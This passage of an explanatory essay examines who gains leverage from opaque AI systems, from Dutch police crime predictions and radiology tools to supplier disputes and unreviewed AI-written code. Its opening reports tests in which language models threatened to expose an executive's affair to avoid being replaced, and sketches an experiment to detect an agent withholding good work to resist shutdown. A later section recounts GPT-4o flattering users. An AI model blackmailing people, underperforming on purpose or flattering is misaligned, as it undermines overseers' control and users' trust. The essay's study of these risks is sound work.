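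Tests that Anthropic published in 2025 come closer. Language models handled email for an invented company, and many of them found out that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace them. They threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. These models made a demand and could withhold their silence, so a model can be the party that bargains. But the situation was contrived and gave the models few other options. Their threat also rested on a secret about the executive, not on the company's need for their work, since the company could replace them.

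To find out whether an agent would use dependence in this way, researchers could let it make a request, such as to go on running after a planned shutdown. They would then give it work that it is known to do well, and vary two things at random: whether they grant the request, and whether the agent has information that a substitute is available. If the agent is using their dependence on it, its work should look like this:

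| | Request granted | Request refused |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | Normal | Worse, until they grant the request |
| Substitute available | Normal | Normal |

Other patterns would have simpler explanations. If the work got worse after every refusal, even when a substitute was available, the wording of the refusal might be affecting the output, since a language model's output depends on all the text it receives. If the work was poor in every condition, the agent might be bad at the task. Researchers would also have to check that no user or supplier had instructed the agent to withhold good work, because then the leverage would belong to that user or supplier.

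The pattern in the table would show that an agent was withholding work to get something. To show that it had leverage, researchers would also need to find that people understood what it wanted and gave in because they could not manage without the agent. In a real organization, researchers could look for this in records of what the agent asked for, how its work changed, and what its users did next.

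Such an agent might have more leverage than a mechanic in some ways and less in others. An employer can replace a stubborn mechanic with a more obliging one, but a second copy of the same model would probably hold out in the same circumstances. Many copies might then behave like a very disciplined union, without needing to organize. But people can restore an earlier version of a model or train the current one to stop holding out, which no employer can do to a mechanic. If restoring the earlier version cost a firm 600, including any loss in the quality of the work, the firm would have no reason to give the agent anything that cost more than that.

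## How people who interpret opaque systems gain influence

When nobody can explain a model's outputs, the people who must act on them may turn to an interpreter, meaning someone who seems able to explain them. The most detailed account of how interpreters gain influence is Waardenburg's *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), which describes 31 months of fieldwork, from October 2016 to April 2019, with Dutch police intelligence officers who had to make sense of crime predictions. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva published a version of the study in 2022 as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

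Waardenburg worked in an intelligence department of about 15 full-time staff at one police station in a large city. She watched the officers for 565 hours, did some of their work, and held 33 formal interviews with officers, managers and the data scientists who built the system.

### What the system predicted

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) divided the country into squares 125 metres wide and estimated how likely a given crime, such as burglary or car theft, was in each. The data scientists trained it on three years of history for every square, with a snapshot every two weeks. Each snapshot contained 28 facts about past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 about the population, such as the average house price. CAS showed the riskiest squares in colour on a map.

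The data scientists used logistic regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. Like the simple model of factory stoppages, it adds up weighted facts, but it also includes a constant and turns the total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the constant is −5, recent burglaries add 2, house prices add 0.8, and everything else adds 0.2. Then z is −2 and the probability is about 12%. Without the contribution from recent burglaries, z would be −4 and the probability about 2%. Anyone with the weights could therefore say that recent burglaries were the main reason for this high estimate.

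The intelligence officers wanted to know which variables mattered for a particular prediction, and one said that even a top three would help. Another explained that if a prediction came from past crimes, he could suggest patrols, but if it came from the wealth of the area, the police should warn residents to improve their locks. The data scientists gave them only the list of variables. They said the algorithm did not easily display which ones mattered, and that its reasoning was probably too complex for people to follow.

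Waardenburg accepts that the amount of data and the number of predictions made CAS opaque in practice, even to the data scientists. That is plausible for the system as a whole, but with an ordinary logistic regression it should have been possible to list the largest contributions to a single prediction. The list would have had limits, because a regression can divide a contribution among related variables fairly arbitrarily, and a variable that helps predict burglary need not cause it. Still, some of the opacity was probably shallow in Müller's sense, since the police could have found out more than they did.

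The managers showed little interest in learning how the system worked. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists worked in another building and met the officers about twice a year.

### From passing on predictions to replacing them

Before CAS, the intelligence officers worked in a back office, searching databases on behalf of their colleagues. The job had low status and required no knowledge of technology or police work. After a trial in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy recommended that these officers update the predictions, interpret them and explain them to managers. One data scientist thought they needed no technical knowledge for this, because "they just get the maps".

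At first, the officers simply passed the predictions on. To make the weekly list, they had to choose a time slot from a drop-down menu 168 times. They included every prediction because they were afraid of leaving out one that came true. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

The officers then tried to work out the reasons for the predictions from police reports. For example, they wondered why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who come home to a burgled house often know only that it happened between, say, 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the officers concluded that CAS treated such a burglary as happening at 8 a.m. They suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that the existing one was the only one scientifically proven. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted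 that the place was a car park.

The officers had more success with the managers, who wanted short, concrete advice and the names of possible suspects. The officers cut the list from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations. They deleted burglary predictions for places that had had no burglaries the week before, and added details such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. These details were plausible reasons for a burglary, but the officers did not know whether they had anything to do with the prediction.

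Eventually the officers stopped relying on CAS. They asked their local IT desk for an Excel tool to label and search police reports. It estimated when crimes had usually happened but made no predictions. The officers used it to identify problems themselves, and sometimes checked their findings against CAS. They then showed the managers a single slide with a brief recommendation and no source. Waardenburg calls the three stages messenger, interpreter and curator. The managers did not know that by the last stage the officers were hardly interpreting CAS.

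### What influence the officers gained

The managers gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings and usually sent police where the officers recommended. The officers had previously waited for managers to give them tasks, but they came to feel like partners.

The managers trusted the recommendations partly because they overestimated the evidence that CAS worked. One said he expected the recommendations to be valuable because people who knew about CAS had thought about them. The station had also won an award after burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg notes that burglaries may have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. The fall therefore doesn't show that either CAS or the officers' editing worked, and it is especially weak evidence for CAS because the officers were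 deleting most of its predictions by then.

The intelligence officers do not seem to have sought influence. Other people gave them the task, and they spent a long time trying to understand CAS and share what they learned with the data scientists. But they chose to hide the replacement. The head of their department said they should keep such choices from the managers to avoid bothering them, and that the managers needed only a clear recommendation. The managers did tend to look at their phones during explanations. Unlike the tobacco mechanics, who had to stop people from learning about repairs, the officers had an audience that did not want to learn.

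It is therefore hard to say how much of their influence came from the model's opacity. Opacity pushed them towards police records and made them give up on CAS. But even if the model had been fully transparent, the managers might have wanted someone to turn its predictions into a recommendation. Waardenburg adds that the hierarchy and the police's preference for brevity shaped what happened, so interpreters elsewhere may gain more or less influence. At meetings, however, she heard officers from other stations express a similar view that they needed to replace the predictions.

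The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025 after an evaluation, according to the entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. Staff had combined the system's results with other police information to make a recommendation, a process described under "human intervention" in the entry. At the station Waardenburg studied, that arrangement had allowed staff to disregard the system without telling managers.

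### Radiologists who checked for themselves

An opaque system does not always create a role for an interpreter. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, observing more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months from January 2019. The radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the result from an AI tool, which gave no reasons. The tool's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most cases.

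| Diagnosis | What the doctors could examine | Circumstances | What they did when the tool disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Detailed CT scans, which they could view in thin slices, and sometimes earlier scans | Busy, but they thought the tool was worth the extra time | Examined the spot again and regularly changed their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, medical history and sometimes other images | More than 100 patients a day, at under three minutes each on average | Glanced at the result and usually dismissed it |
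| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | A simpler task, which they had felt fairly sure about | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed their minds |

One lung specialist found that the tool had marked three possible nodules he had not reported. He examined each spot, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another specialist contacted a technician when the tool failed to load and was reluctant to finish her report without it.

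Doctors in all three departments readily accepted results that matched their own opinion. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that doctors who do not question a tool may also blindly accept results that differ from their opinion, but the breast and bone-age specialists they describe mostly ignored such results.

The lung specialists never learned why the tool had marked a spot, but they used the scan to check whether it was a nodule. This partly answers the argument in *Critical Engagement* (2025) that doctors should be able to understand how a model reaches its recommendations so that they can engage with them critically. The argument fits the bone-age tool better. That tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while the doctors' standards went up in whole years. The doctors also could not tell which bones it had relied on. A map of the most relevant parts of the X-ray was technically possible,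 but the hospital had not installed one.

The departments differed in several ways, so the study cannot show whether time, better images or something else made the lung specialists more willing to question the tool. It also lacked the long-term patient records needed to judge whether the doctors or the tool was right when they disagreed.

Interpreters gain influence only when their audience cannot check the system's output or does not want to. Nobody in these departments gained influence by explaining the tool to others, because the doctor who saw its result could also examine the images and was responsible for the diagnosis. The police managers were responsible for deciding where to send people, but they left the checking to someone else.

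Newer tools may change how doctors respond to AI. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, although the profession is still growing. As tools improve, doctors take a bigger risk when they dismiss one without looking. In Radiology Today, Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-founded a radiology AI company, argued that what researchers know about doctors' biases in using AI comes from fairly narrow tools, and that the findings could be different for systems that detect many conditions at once.

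### Hiding skill with generative AI

CAS and the radiology tools each did one narrow task, and the employer chose them. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, can help with much of an office worker's job, and many people use it without telling their employer.

For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week, including a trainee solicitor, an accountant and two software engineers. The interviews took place in December 2024 and January 2025, so they cover earlier models, which participants used mostly for drafting, coding and answering questions.

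Many interviewees thought it was important to remove signs that they had used AI. Some did this because they found the raw output generic or wrong for the context. Removing the signs also made them feel like experts. A lecturer used guidelines for catching students who rely on AI to remove words such as "delves" from his own writing. Others wanted to avoid disapproval. The trainee solicitor kept quiet around older colleagues, who she thought would tell her to use books. A cybersecurity engineer did not want to admit to using AI while her employer's policy was still a draft.

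One interviewee came close to having a trade secret. When a colleague asked him to fix an Excel formula, he got the answer from an AI tool and did not tell her. "She thought I was a genius," he said. His advantage, like the Chamberlens' with their forceps, depended on secrecy, since she could have copied his method as soon as she saw it.

Xia and colleagues also cite survey data showing that 53% of employees do not tell their employers that they use generative AI. This figure probably overstates how common guarding is. A data analyst in the interviews would have loved to explain her methods, but her colleagues only wanted the answer. Others shared what they knew. One software engineer learned from a weekly meeting that he could use AI to test code, and an HR officer was urging her supervisor to persuade his bosses to adopt it.

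People can therefore guard their skill with these tools, partly because others can't easily observe private AI use. But this skill lacks most of what made the mechanics' know-how so valuable. The people in this study hid their AI use individually, newcomers could learn from social media or by experimenting, and a colleague could usually open the same tool. Some people were much better than others at spotting mistakes in the output, largely because they knew their own field.

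The sample was small and included only regular users, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Better evidence of guarded know-how would be a team that controlled who learned its methods of prompting and checking a model, and won concessions because its employer could not get the same results without it. No such team appears in the interviews. They do show that people who hide their use of AI give their colleagues fewer chances to learn.

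### Controlling an explanation instead of a repair

A tobacco worker could tell whether a repair had worked by seeing whether her machine ran, even if she did not understand the repair. A police manager had no such way to check an explanation of a prediction, and often neither did the intelligence officer who gave the explanation.

Even the results of acting on the advice were ambiguous. At the end of a shift, patrol officers had to report that they had visited a predicted location. One officer gave the example of reporting that they had seen nothing, which could have been because the patrol had scared off a burglar or because no burglar had been coming.

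The managers could have tested the recommendations by following a random half of them and comparing burglaries in the two sets of places. They could also have compared the officers' choices with the original CAS predictions and with a simple list of recently burgled streets. But good recommendations would not prove the explanations right, because the officers might correctly pick a street and wrongly blame its locks. To test that explanation, the police could help a random half of such streets replace old locks and see whether burglaries fell there.

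Without such tests, an interpreter's leverage depends on what other people believe the explanations are worth. If managers think the explanations save them 1,000 a week, they might concede up to that much to keep getting them, even if the explanations are false and save nothing. The interpreter loses that leverage if the managers find out. A mechanic would still have leverage if everyone knew exactly what his repairs were worth, because the managers would still need working machines.

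Interpreters are also easier to compete with than mechanics, because a rival only has to sound convincing and doesn't have to make the machine run. A language model can write a plausible explanation in seconds. Trust, local knowledge and access to records give an established interpreter some protection. The intelligence officers had all three, and they had also learned what their managers wanted to hear.

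The officers' position was weakest while they were explaining CAS. If the data scientists had added the three main reasons for each prediction to the map, managers could have seen that some of the officers' explanations were wrong. Once the officers were doing their own analysis, their skill was more like a mechanic's, and losing CAS would not necessarily have made them less useful. But they kept this change secret from managers, who still thought the recommendations came from CAS and might have trusted the officers less if they had asked about the source.

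It may take a long time for anyone to question a system's output. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported on OxRec, an algorithm that probation services used to estimate whether someone would reoffend. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), somebody had swapped formulas in it, so it had never predicted the risk accurately, and about a quarter of the assessments were wrong. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reported that probation services used it about 44,000 times a year in advice to judges and prosecutors. The errors had been affecting decisions since 2018, according to OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026). OxRec's formulas were simple enough for inspectors to find the mistake once they looked,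 but a judge reading the advice would have had no obvious reason to suspect it.

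## How suppliers and managers benefit from opacity they did not create

People can benefit from a model's opacity even if nobody chose to make it opaque. Similarly, a farmer with a deep well can charge his neighbours for water during a drought he did not cause. The Dutch intelligence officers gained influence from a prediction system that other people had built. Attackers can benefit too, because owners who do not understand a system may not notice when somebody manipulates it.

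Suppliers have more to withhold than the intelligence officers did. A supplier may understand its model only slightly better than its customers do, but it usually decides who can use the model, what they pay, when to change or retire it, and what to tell people about it. It is less clear whether the supplier would lose any of this power if everyone understood the model.

### OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor

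Cursor is a programming tool that gives users access to AI models from several suppliers. Elon Musk's company SpaceX recently bought it, and *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* (Hart, 2026) gives the price as about $60 billion. In late August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (Moon, 2026) gives the planned date as 12 November.

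OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service (Slashdot, *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor*, 2026). It had some grounds for doubt, because Musk had admitted under oath that another of his companies, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). But the two sides are also competitors, and Kitson's *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (2026) treats the decision to cut off Cursor as part of a long-running conflict between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

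Cursor itself had good alternatives. Hart reports that its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled only 5% of its AI traffic. Truell had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and more than 5% of users may have relied on those models. A programmer might send most of her work to another model and still rely on OpenAI's for the hardest problems.

The AI Downside estimates that roughly a million people pay for Cursor. Those who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models could buy access directly from OpenAI and connect it to Cursor. Popular AI (2026) warns in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that this is only a partial replacement, because several of Cursor's most convenient features need model access that runs through Cursor.

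OpenAI distanced itself somewhat from a customer it did not trust, and gave up whatever Cursor was paying. Cursor had about eleven weeks to adjust, which The AI Downside describes as the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor's users had to rearrange their work, though they had no part in the dispute.

OpenAI clearly had the ability to refuse. Whether it used this as leverage is less clear, since it named nothing in its announcement that SpaceX could do to change the decision. A mechanic who resigns also refuses to work, but he gets nothing for it. OpenAI may have made its other customers more careful about its terms, which would be a kind of concession, but that is speculation. If Truell's figure is right, OpenAI could not have demanded much from Cursor anyway.

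The opacity of OpenAI's models hardly mattered. Cursor would have had the same problem with a program that everyone understood if the only copies were on OpenAI's computers.

The earlier breach by xAI, which Hart describes as the use of outputs from OpenAI's models, shows more about what a supplier has to guard. A company can train its own model on another model's answers without understanding either model, and if the new one is good enough, customers have less need for the original. Suppliers therefore commonly forbid this in their terms. The tobacco mechanics forbade operators to adjust their own machines for a similar reason.

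### Changing a model without understanding it

Suppliers can also change a model while customers are using it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model started flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. Within days, the company began restoring an earlier version. It later concluded that several changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, had probably combined to cause the problem.

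OpenAI had not understood its model well enough to predict the flattery, but it could still undo the update because that required only a copy of the earlier weights. ChatGPT's users could see that something was wrong, perhaps sooner than OpenAI did, but they had to wait for the company to fix it.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and complained loudly. Within about a day, the company promised to restore it for paying subscribers. Users had some leverage because they could cancel their subscriptions and were complaining at the same time. But OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

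Opacity probably contributed something to OpenAI's position in August. Nobody could write down exactly what made GPT-4o's replies feel the way they did, so its admirers could not give another company a specification for a model that replied the same way. They wanted the original weights, which only OpenAI had.

### Whether understanding a model would free its customers

For a business, opacity matters mainly because it makes switching suppliers more expensive. Suppose a firm uses a supplier's model for 200 routine jobs, and a rival's model is just as good on average. Nobody can tell from the weights which jobs the rival's model would get wrong, so the firm has to test all 200, which takes 400 hours at two hours each. If engineers understood both models well enough to narrow the risk to 20 jobs, testing would take 40 hours. Opacity therefore adds 360 hours of testing, and the supplier can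 charge extra, up to the cost of those hours, before the firm has a reason to leave.

The supplier can easily lose this advantage. If it retires the old version of its model, the firm has to test the new one anyway, so it might as well test the rival's at the same time. The firm could also prepare automated tests that run on any model, which would cut the 400 hours to very few. Popular AI makes the related point that programmers depend on other companies' decisions if their prompts, project rules and tests work with only one supplier on one platform.

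Opacity also hurts suppliers, because they cannot promise what their models will do, and customers who cannot predict a model's errors may refuse to use it for anything important. A bank that fully understood a model might trust it with far more of its lending, and would then lose more if the supplier withdrew it. So customers' better understanding of a model could increase the supplier's leverage, as long as the supplier still controlled access.

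It is hard to say in general whether suppliers would be weaker if people understood their models, because suppliers would still have the only copies.

### What open weights change

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who has downloaded Qwen3-32B, the open model in which Cammarata counted neurons, can keep running that copy even if its developer stops offering it. Open models therefore help separate the two sources of leverage. A developer that publishes the weights gives up control of access but does not explain the model, although more researchers can then study it.

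| | Only the supplier has copies | Customers have their own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain the model | The supplier can refuse service, raise prices or change the model, and customers have to test any replacement thoroughly | The developer cannot take the copies back, but customers may be stuck with errors nobody can explain |
| Engineers understand the model | The supplier can still refuse service, but customers can judge the alternatives more cheaply | Customers can keep the model, repair it, or pay any competent engineer to do so |

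Opacity is not the main source of a supplier's leverage. Publishing the weights ends the developer's power to cut a customer off, even though it does little to make the model less opaque.

A developer that releases a model's weights still has some leverage. It can keep its next model closed, and customers who need the improvement will have to accept its terms. If a closed model is better than the open ones, its supplier can charge for the difference. Many firms also lack the computers to run a large model, so they rent them, and their owner can refuse service. But several companies can host the same open model, and a customer can switch between them without changing the weights, so it has much less to test.

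Customers who escape a supplier's control also lose its help. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o from all of ChatGPT's users. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on other people's computers, and may not know who still uses the faulty one.

### Secrecy on top of unchosen opacity

Developers also keep some of what they know about their models secret. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and also interviewed staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The data included training metrics, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential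 RSI in 2027*).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore learn that METR saw nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration, but they cannot check the reasoning behind that conclusion.

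The company said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. In a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, added that the information was highly commercially sensitive. Both reasons are credible. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing methods that helped rivals go faster would have worked against that and reduced the company's lead. Since the same redactions serve both purposes, an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered.

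White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. But she refused to give the committee the full report. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private. This seems right, although every extra reader makes a leak somewhat more likely. He also thought that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety. That is less convincing, because the company's reason was partly about safety.

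The full report might not have settled much. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. Anthropic was therefore withholding evidence that it did not fully understand. Publishing it would still have let others suggest interpretations that neither organization had thought of.

A report that Anthropic published in August is a clearer example of secrecy, because the company had a number that its readers did not. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version that METR was allowed to read, in which the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible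 that the true figure was above 2.

METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less than 2" is accurate for 1.97, but it would be just as accurate for 1.2. Chan and Huamani report that METR judged the public report to have understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

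This secrecy was more limited than the tobacco mechanics'. A foreman who found no manual in the shop had no way of knowing what he was missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had also invited METR in. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He also supported a congressional subpoena of the company, which would leave it no choice.

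Developers may also be able to decide who gets to collect new evidence. An institute can learn a lot by testing a model that nobody can explain, but it needs access to the model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. White wrote in December that the company valued its work with the government's AI Security Institute and wanted to continue it.

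Governments need this evidence and access, so Anthropic has potential leverage over them. Nothing in the letters suggests that it asked for anything in return. It gained protection for its lead and more control over what others could check.

### Managers who say that they cannot explain a decision

An official can benefit from a system's opacity without controlling the system. If someone challenges a decision, he can say that the computer made it and that nobody knows how.

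Müller argues that people who ask why a system turned them down want reasons that would justify the decision, not just its causes. In his view, the practical aim of research on explainable AI is to help the people who use a system explain the decisions they base on it, and the system does not have to explain itself. A bank manager who can't say why a neural network gave an applicant a score of 0.41 should still be able to say why the bank uses the network, how often it is wrong, and what the applicant can do if she thinks it made a mistake. The network's opacity is a poor excuse for failing to answer those questions, because he could have found out the answers.

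A dispute over teachers' jobs in Houston, Texas, involved both inability and unwillingness to explain. The school district rated teachers partly by a score that a software company, SAS, calculated from their students' test results. A teacher could lose her job because of a low score. SAS kept its software secret from the teachers and the district.

The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal court ruled on which of its claims could go to trial. According to the ruling, the district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to check them, and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, although he saw much more of the computer code than a teacher could.

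The district had also told teachers that it could not recalculate just one person's score. If it changed one teacher's data, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

| What the district did | Whether it had a choice |
|---|---|
| It did not show teachers how SAS calculated their scores | Not once it had agreed to SAS's terms, but it could have sought other terms or bought a different product |
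| It did not check the scores | Yes, it could have paid for at least a partial audit |
| It did not promptly correct individual mistakes | Yes, though correcting them would have been expensive |
| It used the scores in decisions about people's jobs | Yes |

Only the first of these comes close to a real inability to explain, and even that resulted partly from a contract the district had signed.

The court let the teachers' claim about unfair procedure go ahead and dismissed their other claims, including one that the scores were too irrational to use. It did not think SAS had to give up its secrets. It thought the right remedy was to overturn the policy if a public body makes important decisions about people's jobs with a secret algorithm and this denies them a fair procedure. The two sides settled that October, before a trial could decide whether the district had broken the law. The district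 agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

The district benefited from the secrecy, because a score that nobody can check is much harder for a teacher to dispute than the opinion of a head teacher who has watched her lessons. The ruling does not show that the district adopted the scores to avoid explaining itself, and the district may have believed that they were fairer than a head teacher's opinion.

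SAS chose to keep secret the statistical model that produced the scores. If it had used a large neural network instead, it might have been unable to explain the scores even to a judge. The district would then have had a better excuse for not explaining them, but not for failing to check them, leaving mistakes in place, or using them to decide who kept a job. The Dutch probation services, whose algorithm contained swapped formulas for years, would have had no excuse for failing to check it either. They could have compared its predictions with what offenders went on to do, even without understanding the formulas.

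A manager who blames a system wants people to believe that he has no choice, so that they will stop asking, whereas a mechanic wants them to know that he can refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator can do better if he is unable to give way, as long as the other side believes he is unable to. A head teacher who says that the computer set a rating and that he cannot change it has the same advantage if people believe him, whether or not his claim is true.

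Managers can use ignorance as an excuse only while someone else suffers the consequences. Before the settlement in Houston, a teacher could lose her job over a wrong score, and the school district lost little by not checking. Afterwards, the district could not use a score to dismiss anyone unless the score could be verified, so it had a reason to check.

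## How opacity produces risks that nobody owns

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) draws on 21 interviews with clinicians, computer scientists, legal experts and others who work on medical AI. One computer scientist, who once worked in a medical institution's IT department, recalled that its laboratory system had produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. That system may not have used AI, but the interviewees thought AI models could fail unnoticed in the same way. The Houston school district benefited when teachers could not check their scores, but it is hard to see who benefited from the wrong laboratory results.

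### How a risk loses its owner

When a hospital builds a model, one small team may have everything it needs to own the risk: knowledge, authority and a reason to act. Suppose the model predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team can lose its hold on the risk in a few ordinary steps:

| What happens | Who could notice that the model is wrong | Who could correct it | Who suffers if it is wrong |
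|---|---|---|---|
| The team launches the model and checks it every week | The team | The team | Patients, and the team's reputation |
| The engineer who knows the model best takes another job | The remaining team members, in part | The engineer's replacement, after some training | Patients |
| The hospital's bed-planning system starts to use the predictions | Nobody who plans beds | The team, which has not heard about the new use | Patients, including some who never had sepsis |
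| The laboratory buys a new analyser, which changes the model's inputs | The laboratory knows about the analyser but not about the model | The team, if someone tells it | Patients |

Each of these decisions is reasonable, and nobody hides anything. The interviewees had seen much of this happen. One said their group kept training junior engineers, who then left for better jobs. Another had found that a model's accuracy depended on which scanner produced the images.

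The errors may also be too scattered for anyone to see a pattern. One interviewee imagined a tool that worked badly for middle-aged Muslim women. If a nurse saw it fail for one such patient and again a few months later, and a colleague had seen something similar the year before, each failure would look like a one-off.

When Owens and colleagues asked who should monitor the models, people tended to name someone else. A machine-learning researcher thought it was not a researcher's job and that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software to do it. Hospitals often count on doctors to catch errors, which a legal expert compared to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a soccer field.

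Owens and colleagues do not think this is all accidental. Nearly all the interviewees knew that models deteriorate, but they said institutions kept adopting them for fear of being left behind. A hospital that doesn't monitor its models may also escape liability for failures it never learns about. The interviews support the first motive better than the second, which comes mainly from earlier research on what the sociologist Linsey McGoey calls strategic ignorance. In either case, a hospital's directors know enough to pay someone to look for failures, even if they know nothing about a particular one. The risk stays unowned partly because they have not made it anyone's job.

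The 21 interviewees were all involved in academic research, and they are too few to show how common the problem is. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not continuously check for drift, a loss of accuracy as conditions change.

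### Code that its maintainers do not understand

Within months, AI can leave people at software companies without an understanding of the systems they are responsible for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it into the product.

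In April 2026, the company was close to its target and labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated tools had begun reviewing more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company measured its success by counting merged changes, so its headline figure did not reflect that review had become less thorough.

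This does not show that the code got worse. Developers reversed changes, or fixed them afterwards, at the same rates as before. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human ones. But people usually reverse a change only after they notice a problem. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 problems that AI-written changes had introduced into public software, and 22.7% of them were still in the latest version, some after more than nine months. The AI-written changes also introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. These figures alone do not show whether people would have done better.

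Code can work well even if nobody understands it, but then nobody is ready to repair it. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for programming and surveyed 80 more. One participant had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Interviewees said code was entering their systems faster than they could understand it.

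They also found that a supplier's model update could change how their agents behaved, even when they had changed nothing themselves. The supplier knows about the update but not what each customer has built on the model, and the customer may not expect a change.

Developers who do not know why code was written a certain way often ask whoever wrote it, but if an AI agent wrote it, there may be nobody to ask. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources about this loss of understanding. Several writers said the loss stays hidden while the code works and passes its tests, until someone has to change or repair it. One contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. People who write about a problem have usually run into it, so these accounts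 cannot show how common it is.

A company may not realize how few people understand its code. A common measure of this risk is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Researchers estimate it from records of who contributed which code, because developers used to have to write code themselves and normally understood what they wrote. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that AI has made these estimates meaningless, because the record looks the same whether a developer studied an AI-written change or merged it unread.

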